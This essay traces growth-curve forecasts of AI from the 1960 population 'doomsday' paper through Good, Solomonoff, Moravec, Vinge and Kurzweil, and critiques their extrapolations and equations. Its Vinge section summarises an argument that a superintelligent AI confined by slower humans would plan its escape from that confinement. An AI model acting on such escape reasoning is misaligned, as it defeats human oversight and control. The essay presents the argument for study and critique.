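# From Kurzweil's Accelerating-Returns Curves to Today's AI Risk Graphs

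## What a growth curve can and cannot predict

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on growth curves. The forecaster plots something measurable, such as the speed of computers, against time and extends the trend to estimate when machines will match or surpass human beings. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous with charts he published from 1999 onward, and critics called his work pseudo-science. People now use similar graphs to argue about whether, and how soon, AI could become dangerous.

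Anyone who extends a line on a graph to say when AI will become powerful or dangerous makes three assumptions, any of which can be false while the others are true. The first is that the measured series will keep growing as it has so far. The second is that a particular threshold on that series, such as the computing power of the human brain, matters. The third is about what will happen in the world once the series crosses that threshold.

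People have filled in these steps in different ways. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge reasoned, largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware, that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030. Kurzweil plotted a century of computing machines by the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, and argued that technological growth speeds itself up. Today's AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, extend newer trend lines. One of these, from the nonprofit METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), shows the length of the tasks that successive AI models can complete.

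### Four kinds of growth

A forecaster needs a formula to extend a series, and four recur in these debates. In each, x is the quantity measured, t is time, e is about 2.718, and the other letters are constants the forecaster chooses to fit the data.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, as fixed interest does to a savings account:

x = A · e^(rt)

Here A is the starting value and r the growth rate. The doubling time, about 0.69 divided by r, never changes.

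In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

x = A · e^(B · e^(ct))

Each doubling takes less time than the one before it, although x remains finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a particular date, T:

x = A / (T − t)

Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time before T. Because no physical quantity can become infinite, a real trend of this shape must break down before T.

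Logistic growth, or the S-curve, has a ceiling, M, and reaches half of it at the date t₀:

x = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The rate of growth depends on how much growth has already happened and how much room remains. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply freely at first, then more slowly as they run short of grass.

The table shows how one hypothetical quantity grows under each formula. In every column, it starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 percent a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 5, and the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in year 50.

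| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 40 | 2.02 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 2.33 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 100 | 3.76 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |

The columns describe very different futures, but after ten years the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 3 percent. Modest measurement error would hide that difference, so a forecaster with only those ten years of data would have no good reason to prefer one column to another.

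The same difficulty arises with real data. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted several formulas to six long records of progress in data storage, data transmission and computing speed, most of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They rejected the plain exponential in all six cases because doubling times had shrunk, but they could not decide among the faster alternatives: a hyperbolic curve, a double exponential, and two exponentials joined at a break. The fitted curves lay close together over the years with data, but beyond those years "the extrapolations diverge wildly". The hyperbolic fits gave dates at which the curves would reach infinity, but the margins of error were so wide that Nagy and colleagues considered the dates meaningless.

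An approaching ceiling is just as hard to see. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, calculated how far an S-curve falls behind the exponential it resembles early on. When the S-curve has completed a fraction p of its growth, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by p/(1 − p). The gap is 11 percent at 10 percent of the ceiling and 15 percent at 13 percent, and the exponential is not twice as high until the halfway point. Modis treats the 15 percent gap as the point where nobody could still confuse the two curves, but that depends on how noisy the data are. Assuming an S-curve from the outset and solving for its ceiling does not help much either. Cook (2025) warns in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* that the attempt is hopeless with data from the left end alone.

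A forecaster who knows that growth must eventually slow therefore still knows little about when. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post of May 2026, gives examples of people who predicted a slowdown too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly projected the same for new solar power, but both trends continued. The post recommends studying the process behind the curve. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people remain susceptible can estimate the curve's ceiling before growth slows. For a process that nobody understands, the post suggests assuming that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. That estimate depends on when one says the trend began.

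### Logarithmic axes and Moore's law

Most of the graphs in this debate have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor rather than addition of the same amount. Evenly spaced marks might be labeled 10, 100 and 1,000, instead of the 10, 20 and 30 of an ordinary axis. Each tenfold step is one order of magnitude.

The logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the exponential formula gives

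log x = log A + rt

which is the equation of a line that starts at log A and rises by r each year. A straight line on such a graph therefore means a constant growth factor, and a steeper line means a larger one. Double exponential and hyperbolic growth still curve upward on this axis. Logistic growth begins as a nearly straight line and then bends over until it is flat.

An exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and statisticians understand very well how to fit straight lines, as Cook (2025) points out in *Trying to fit exponential data*. Fitting S-curves is much less reliable. A logarithmic axis also removes the illusion of a "knee", the point where an exponential on ordinary axes seems to shoot upward after running flat for a long time. Anyone can move the knee by changing the vertical scale.

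The logarithmic axis can also make a forecast look more exact than it is. On a chart ten centimeters tall that covers ten orders of magnitude, a machine with half the predicted power appears just three millimeters below the trend line. Small errors in the slope also compound. Over forty years, a quantity that doubles every 22 months ends up about three and a half times as large as one that doubles every 24 months, although the two lines would be hard to tell apart on a chart of the first few years.

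The best-known straight line of this kind is Moore's law. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then research director at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He projected 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Others have since applied the "law", with varying doubling times, to almost every measure of computer hardware.

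### Series, threshold and consequence

Trends like Moore's law can be useful for predicting future progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies. From successive points in the past, they estimated each trend using only the six most recent data points available at that point, then forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They compared more than 6,000 of these forecasts with the actual costs.

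Their model treats progress as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the steady trend and n(t) is that year's random shock. A shock does not fade away: one bad year raises the cost in every later year. The model implies that the average squared error of a forecast grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes behind the estimate. The τ term comes from the shocks that pile up after the forecast, and the τ² term from the forecaster's imperfect knowledge of the slope. With m equal to 5, the expression is 1.2 for one year ahead and 100 for twenty years ahead. Since these are squared errors, the typical error at twenty years is about nine times the error at one year.

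The actual errors grew with time much as this expression predicts, though their sizes matched only after Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years tending to come in runs. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Their results support extrapolation with realistic error bars. The price of solar modules, for instance, had fallen by about 10 percent a year, and they estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. But not every technology gets steadily cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about as much when they wrote as it had in 1890.

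All of this evidence concerns the series and contributes little to the other two steps, as a simple example shows. Suppose a collector starts with one book and doubles the collection every year. After ten years the collector has 1,024 books, and the yearly counts lie exactly on a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A friend extends the line and predicts that in year 17 the collection will pass 100,000 books, the size of the local college's library, and that the collector will then know as much as the college's professors.

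The curve fits perfectly, which gives some reason to expect more books next year, at least while the house has room for them. But the fit doesn't show that 100,000 is the number that matters, since the friend took that figure from another source. Nor does it show whether the collector reads the books. More years of perfect doubling would strengthen the forecast of the book count, but not the forecast of the collector's learning.

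The friend could reply that the exact threshold hardly matters when growth is this fast. Raising it a hundredfold, to 10 million books, moves the date by less than seven years. This is a real attraction of exponential forecasts, since a tenfold increase takes only 3.3 doublings. But how far the date could move depends on the doubling time and on how uncertain the threshold is, and for the human brain that uncertainty is very large.

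Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence and consulted more than 30 experts to write *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10 percent. The plausible range alone spans four orders of magnitude, or about 13 doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, the low and high ends are some 27 years apart, so a forecaster who predicted the hardware trend perfectly could still be wrong by that much about when computers will be powerful enough to match the brain.

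Carlsmith's figures also show that hardware can reach a threshold without producing the expected AI. In 2020 a processor that cost about $10,000 could perform roughly 10^14 operations per second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10^17. Machines had already reached the levels he thought most plausible for matching the brain, but he cautioned that this did not mean AI as capable as the brain would appear soon. A computer also needs suitable memory and the right software, and creating that software might be very hard. In modern AI, developers create it by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. Vinge and Kurzweil's generation knew the software objection and had answers to it, but those answers had to rely on evidence other than the hardware curve.

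Some claimed consequences of AI would make the growth curve itself unreliable. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of AI, distinguished three views. The first is that smooth curves let us date the arrival of AI. The second, Vinge's, is that people cannot predict what minds greater than their own will do. The third, from the statistician I. J. Good, is that machines that can design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway rise in machine intelligence. Yudkowsky pointed out that these views conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099 assumes that its arrival won't change the pace of progress. If Good was right, the old growth rate will stop applying soon after such AI arrives, so a forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion can use the curve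 to estimate when it might begin but not how fast it would go.

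## First dated forecasts: from population curves to Vinge, 1960 to 1998

### A population curve that reached infinity

In 1960 three researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois fitted a growth curve to the human population and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, used 24 estimates of world population, the earliest for the time of Christ and the latest for 1958. Their formula was

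N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost exactly hyperbolic growth. The typical gap between an estimate and the curve was about 7 percent.

The shape came from a hypothesis about cooperation. Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces an S-curve, and fruit flies in milk bottles do grow that way. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against nature, so extra people might raise the growth rate instead of lowering it. If the growth rate is proportional to N, the number of people added each year is proportional to N²:

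dN/dt ≈ N² / K

where K is a constant, here about 1.79 × 10^11. Doubling the population quadruples the yearly increase. The formula gives these figures for the start of each year:

| Year | Population | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 2.9% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 53% |

The forecast did well for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway to doomsday, the population was still above the forecast. After that, the curve rose much faster than the population. In October 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people, according to TechSpot's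 *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The formula had predicted that number for 2004. The United Nations now expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, as the Austrian newspaper Kurier reported in *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

Population growth began to slow in the 1960s because people had fewer children. The average woman had about 5.3 in 1963 and has about 2.2 today (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown as the end of a feedback loop in which more people led to more technology, which allowed still more people.

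The population therefore stayed close to the formula for some thirty years after the process behind it had stopped working, because it started slightly ahead of the curve, at about 3 billion, and the formula required only modest growth rates at first. Anyone who checked only the total in 1990 would have called the forecast a success. The error was visible earlier in the growth rate, which was falling when the formula required it to rise.

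Von Foerster and colleagues had also offered seemingly strong evidence that their date was stable. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They showed the fit on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic, with the time left until doomsday along the top and the matching calendar years along the bottom. Hyperbolic data form a straight line on such a graph, but only if the forecaster has chosen the right end date.

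It is doubtful how seriously they meant all this. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact day was a joke, since the paper gives the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits curbed it. Von Foerster's paper supports this reading. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two millennia, and it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the average family to just over two children. Births have since fallen to about that level, mostly through families' own choices.

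### Machines that design better machines

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a quantity becomes infinite or a formula stops working, and the word was already in use for technology. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, who died in 1957. Von Neumann thought that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In Ulam's account, he attached no date or measured trend to the remark, and Vinge believes he was thinking of ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds.

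In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, I. J. Good argued that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of humanity, so the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) turned this into the argument that people still cite. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would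 be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument uses no growth curve and leaves the speed of the explosion open. Each machine may be able to improve on the last, but if every improvement is much harder to find than the one before, progress could slow to a crawl or level off. Good separately judged it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That date was wrong, but his argument about what such a machine could do doesn't depend on when the first one appears.

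Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, wrote an equation for the intelligence explosion. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, laid out a series of milestones. He thought the first one still to come, a general theory of problem solving, could take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Machines that could usefully work on improving themselves, and machines that could read almost any English text, might follow in five to ten years. He expected a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in several fields a few years later, and enough copies of it to match the world's computer scientists within about another ten years.

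His model begins at that last point. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial computer scientists. Then

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

The first equation adds researchers as fast as money can buy them. The second makes the growth rate of computing power per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff believed that computing costs were halving about every four years with a community of size 1, which sets A at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Combining the two equations gives

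dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The doomsday equation has the same squared term, with people in place of computer scientists, and the term makes c infinite at a finite date for any positive R. At R = 1, which means spending enough in the first year to duplicate the whole human community, c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. At R = 0.1 it takes 11 years, and at R = 0.01 about 21.5. Cutting spending a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold because computing keeps getting cheaper.

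Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to equal the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would cut that cost about a thousandfold, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity around 2036. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold between 2025 and 2036.

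The hardware trend determined when the machines would become affordable, but he used his own judgment to estimate when anyone would know how to program them. He called the general theory "the most critical bottleneck". The model's second equation also has a problem, and he gave no evidence for it. The number of computer scientists had grown enormously since the 1950s. If progress were proportional to their number, the halving time should have been shrinking for decades, yet he treated it as steady at about four years. Economists have since built and tested similar models of whole economies.

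The idea explains why interest in hyperbolic growth continued after the population curve failed. Alexander suggests that AI might restart the broken loop by letting money, instead of births, produce more researchers.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Solomonoff guessed the cost of computer hardware equivalent to a human brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to work out how much computing a brain does, most influentially in his book *Mind Children* (1988).

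Moravec started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye that processes images before passing them to the brain. Scientists understood the retina's work unusually well, and knew that much of it is detecting edges and movement. About a million nerve fibers carry the results to the brain, so Moravec treated the retina as processing a million-point image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to do the same job at one point. Multiplying a million points by ten images a second and 100 instructions per point gives a billion (10^9) operations per second.

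Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the brain, which has about a thousand times as many nerve cells but weighs some 75,000 times as much. He used a factor of ten thousand, between the two, and in 1988 arrived at 10^13 operations per second, or 10 teraops. The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing for its size as the retina does. Kurzweil later used a figure about a thousand times larger, and Moravec's lies at the bottom of the range that Carlsmith found plausible in 2020.

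Moravec then compared this threshold with a chart of how much computing power a given sum of money had bought in calculating machines since the early twentieth century. He forecast that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 teraops before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The AI researcher Paul Christiano quotes the passage containing this forecast in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A ten-thousandfold fall in price over twenty years means that computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months.

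This forecast of hardware prices was good, and if anything too cautious. Carlsmith gives the example of a $10,000 processor that performed about 10^14 operations per second in 2020. That is equivalent to 10 teraops for $1,000, ten years earlier than forecast, although the price covers only the processor and not a whole computer.

People disagree about whether Moravec also forecast human-level AI for 2010. Yudkowsky, who rejects the method because brains and computers use their operations so differently, attributed that prediction to him and counted it as a failure. Christiano replied that this was probably a misreading, and that he took Moravec to expect transformative effects from AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, went back to the book and found that Moravec predicted human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer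 within 40 years, or by 2028, and machines surpassing people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. The writer Gwern Branwen added that Moravec thought cheap hardware had to come first and research would still need time after that. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after his earlier prediction had come to look less likely over ten more years.

The quoted passage supports the commenters, at least about 1988. In it, Moravec gives 2010 as the date for a $10 million machine with enough raw power and doesn't mention a program to run on it. But this is only a partial defense, because Moravec did expect capable machines to follow the hardware within a few decades, and his chart could not show how long that would take.

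By 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom was treating the gap as a separate problem. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom reviewed estimates of the brain's processing power and of when hardware would match it. He then asked how people might create the software by copying the way brains work, and how hard it would be for neuroscientists to learn enough for this.

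### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge's 1993 essay combined the hardware forecast with Good's intelligence explosion and called the result the Singularity. Vinge described four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could merge closely with computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and he based his range of 2005 to 2030 on the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress. He named years, rather than just saying "within thirty years", because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for three decades.

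Vinge printed no chart, growth rate or formula, and the threshold was as uncertain as it had been for Moravec. He reported on an August 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, where most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single nerve cells compute far more than generally believed, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes about 20 years to close a gap of three orders of magnitude and about 66 to close a gap of ten. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that intelligent machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He did not say how he had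 allowed for that delay.

Vinge used a different kind of argument for what would happen after superhuman minds appeared. Animals adapt to problems mostly at the pace of natural selection. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speed would outpace people as people had outpaced animals, and would create still more intelligent minds on an even shorter time scale. This is Good's argument with an evolutionary analogy added. It doesn't depend on the hardware trend, so if chips had stopped improving in 1994, Vinge's dates would have lost their support without affecting his argument about what superhuman minds would do.

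The same is true of the danger Vinge foresaw. Good had hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge replied that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He thought human extinction was possible and that there might be worse outcomes, given the many ways people treat animals. He did not think governments could prevent the outcome even if they all feared it, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

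Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, with only limited data access to the outside. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Given years to plan, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. People might instead build rules into the machine, but he thought any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than machines without them, so competition would favor the more dangerous machines without rules.

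One of Vinge's own examples limits his prison analogy. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a higher kind, and doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. Speed alone does not solve every problem, so a fast human-level prisoner escapes only if the prison has a flaw that a human-level mind could eventually find. It is reasonable to fear that any prison people design has such a flaw, and a stronger mind might find flaws that no human could, but Vinge had not shown that confinement was impossible.

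Vinge also looked for safer routes to superhuman intelligence. He recommended work on "intelligence amplification", the use of computers to extend human abilities, for instance through chess tournaments for teams of people and machines. He thought this might well be easier than relying on AI alone. But he pointed out that it could create a sinister elite of enhanced people, and that humans have an evolutionary history of deadly competition that a newly designed mind might lack.

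Unusually for a forecaster, Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. If machine intelligence was impossible, or the brain was far more powerful than most researchers believed, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s. He reasoned that further improvements would require design work too complex for people, so progress would stall unless machines could do it.

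The leveling off did not happen. Processor clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, but chipmakers kept increasing the computing power a dollar could buy by methods such as putting more processors on each chip. This is evidence against the particular failure Vinge described, but only weak evidence that a Singularity is coming. Engineers kept the curve rising for years with design software that nobody considered intelligent, so the trend could continue whether or not machines were about to surpass people.

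## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 1999 to 2005

Ray Kurzweil collected his own data, charted it and proposed a law to explain why the trends would last, whereas Vinge had printed no chart and had taken his hardware trend from other people. Kurzweil came to forecasting as an inventor. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls realizing in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing, not because engineers can't make them work. An inventor has to design for the components that will be available when the product is finished, so Kurzweil began to track how fast components improved.

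By the late 1990s, Kurzweil was using the same trends to forecast machine intelligence. According to the blurb of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), reproduced on the website Book Excerptise, computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing power by 2020 and reach human-level abilities soon after. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), an essay published online, set out the premises, data and equations behind such dates.

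### Why Kurzweil expected growth to speed up

The law is a claim about evolutionary processes, which for Kurzweil include biological evolution and technology. Such a process uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next, so each stage comes faster than the last. Engineers, for example, designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. By the early 2000s, as Kurzweil explained on the website Edge, a designer chose some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of detail beneath them.

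In Kurzweil's account, this feedback produces exponential growth. He argued that growth had been even faster because people also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, and by 2005 its revenue exceeded $1 trillion a year.

Kurzweil accepted that no single method can improve forever. He held that each one follows an S-curve, and he called the replacement of an exhausted method a paradigm shift. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum inside them. Transistors, which manufacturers already used in radios, then replaced the tubes. Kurzweil attributed such timing to the growing pressure on researchers to develop a new method as the current one nears its limit.

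Kurzweil also answered the objection that every exponential runs out of resources. Rabbits run out of food, but he argued that technology draws on resources that keep growing, namely the tools that earlier stages created and the variety that human ingenuity and changing markets supply. He expected matter and energy to set a limit eventually, but not in the twenty-first century. Critics later focused on this step from a series of S-curves to unending growth.

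Kurzweil used the Human Genome Project as one illustration. In 1990 scientists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and skeptics thought the rest would take a century or more. But if output doubles every year, the total passes 10,000 such portions in the fourteenth year, and about half the work falls in the last year. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

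The example shows how badly a forecaster can go wrong by assuming a constant pace, but not that feedback always produces acceleration. Progress could still slow if improvements became harder to find, as with Good's intelligence explosion, so Kurzweil needed data on what had happened in computing.

### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's main chart covers 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The horizontal axis shows the year, and the logarithmic vertical axis shows how many calculations per second $1,000 in constant dollars would buy.

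The machines belong to five paradigms. The earliest are electromechanical calculators, like those that processed the 1890 US census. Relay machines followed, then vacuum-tube computers, such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, then computers built from separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, so Kurzweil did not expect growth to end with it. He thought Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would become the sixth paradigm.

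The points curved upward. Kurzweil calculated that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

People tend to remember machines that were unusually good for their time, so famous machines are not a random sample. But an independent series gives a very similar average. The economist William Nordhaus, in *The Progress of Computing*, measured what computers could do and found that their power grew by close to 50 percent a year from 1940 to 2002. The curve Kurzweil fitted to his own data rises by an average of 51 percent a year over the same period.

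The two men's results agree less clearly on the shape of the curve. Nordhaus found a substantial acceleration around the Second World War. This could be part of a steady acceleration or a single shift from slow growth before the war to a faster, roughly constant rate afterward. Nagy and colleagues had longer records but could not tell which it was either.

A forecast of when computers will reach a particular speed also needs an accurate starting level as well as an accurate growth rate. *Trends in the cost of computing*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that the scale on one of Nordhaus's charts appears to differ from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude. A mislabeled axis would not change the growth rate, but a date read from it would be wrong by decades.

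### The equations behind the curve

Kurzweil tried to derive the curve from his premises. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. His simplest model is

V = C₁ · W

W = C₂ · ∫ V dt

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and people gain new knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives

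dW/dt = C₁C₂ · W

which has the solution

W = W₀ · e^(C₁C₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge that people start with. This is ordinary exponential growth, and V grows at the same rate.

To make the curve bend upward, Kurzweil let spending on computation grow exponentially too, and made the rate of new knowledge proportional to spending multiplied by V. If spending grows as e^(at), and k stands for the remaining constants, then

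dW/dt = k · e^(at) · W

Dividing both sides by W shows that knowledge grows at the rate k · e^(at), so the growth rate is itself growing exponentially. The solution is

W = W₀ · exp[(k/a) · (e^(at) − 1)]

which is a double exponential.

The 2001 essay contains a different solution:

V = Cₐ · (C_b^(C_c · t))^(C_d · t)

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this simplifies to

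V = Cₐ · C_b^(C_c · C_d · t²)

This is an exponential of t squared, though Kurzweil called it a double exponential. Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, rather than by a fixed factor as in a double exponential. His mistake did not affect his dates, because he calculated them from a separate formula that is a double exponential. He gave the correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

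Even the corrected model fits the history of computing poorly. It makes the growth rate of computing power proportional to spending. The doubling time fell from three years to one, so the growth rate tripled, but spending rose far more than threefold as a few wartime projects grew into a trillion-dollar industry. In the curve Kurzweil fitted to his data, the growth rate rises by about 1.2 percent a year, so his model implies that spending on computation also grew by only about 1.2 percent a year. Solomonoff's equations have a similar problem with the number of computer scientists. The likely explanation is that improvements took more and more effort to find, which neither model allows for.

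Kurzweil called the assumption V = C₁ · W conservative, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit doubles a computer's speed and a better processor design doubles it again, the two together quadruple it. But his model behaves very differently if knowledge multiplies computing power. Suppose that each additional unit of knowledge raises computing power by the same factor, so that V = V₀ · e^(bW), with W measured from zero at the start. If new knowledge still arrives in proportion to V, then

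dW/dt = C₂V₀ · e^(bW)

and solving for computing power gives

V = V₀ / (1 − t/T), where T = 1/(b · C₂ · V₀)

This is hyperbolic growth, so computing power becomes infinite at time T even if spending never rises. T equals 1 divided by the initial growth rate, which makes the model easy to test. If computing power was doubling every three years in 1910, it should have become infinite in 1914.

Kurzweil worked through an equation of this form in the 2005 appendix. He also considered growth proportional to any power of W above one, which reaches infinity as well. He rejected these cases because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the data matched a double exponential.

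He then suggested another way to reach the double exponential. He argued that the value of a network with n users is roughly proportional to n · log n, because each user benefits from a larger network but gains less from each additional member. Adding a term of the same form, W · log W, to the growth equation produces a double exponential even if spending does not grow.

Kurzweil's equations give little independent support to his forecast. They produce exponential growth, double exponential growth or growth to infinity, depending on how knowledge is assumed to increase computing power, and he preferred the double exponential partly because it looked like his chart.

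### From the fitted curve to the brain

Kurzweil's formula for the twentieth-century machines is

S = 10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 1900, the power of 3.4 equals 1, so the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11, or −5. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4. For 2023, 3.4 raised to the power 1.23 is about 4.505, which makes the exponent about 16.03.

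| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. That is near the top of the range that Carlsmith later found plausible.

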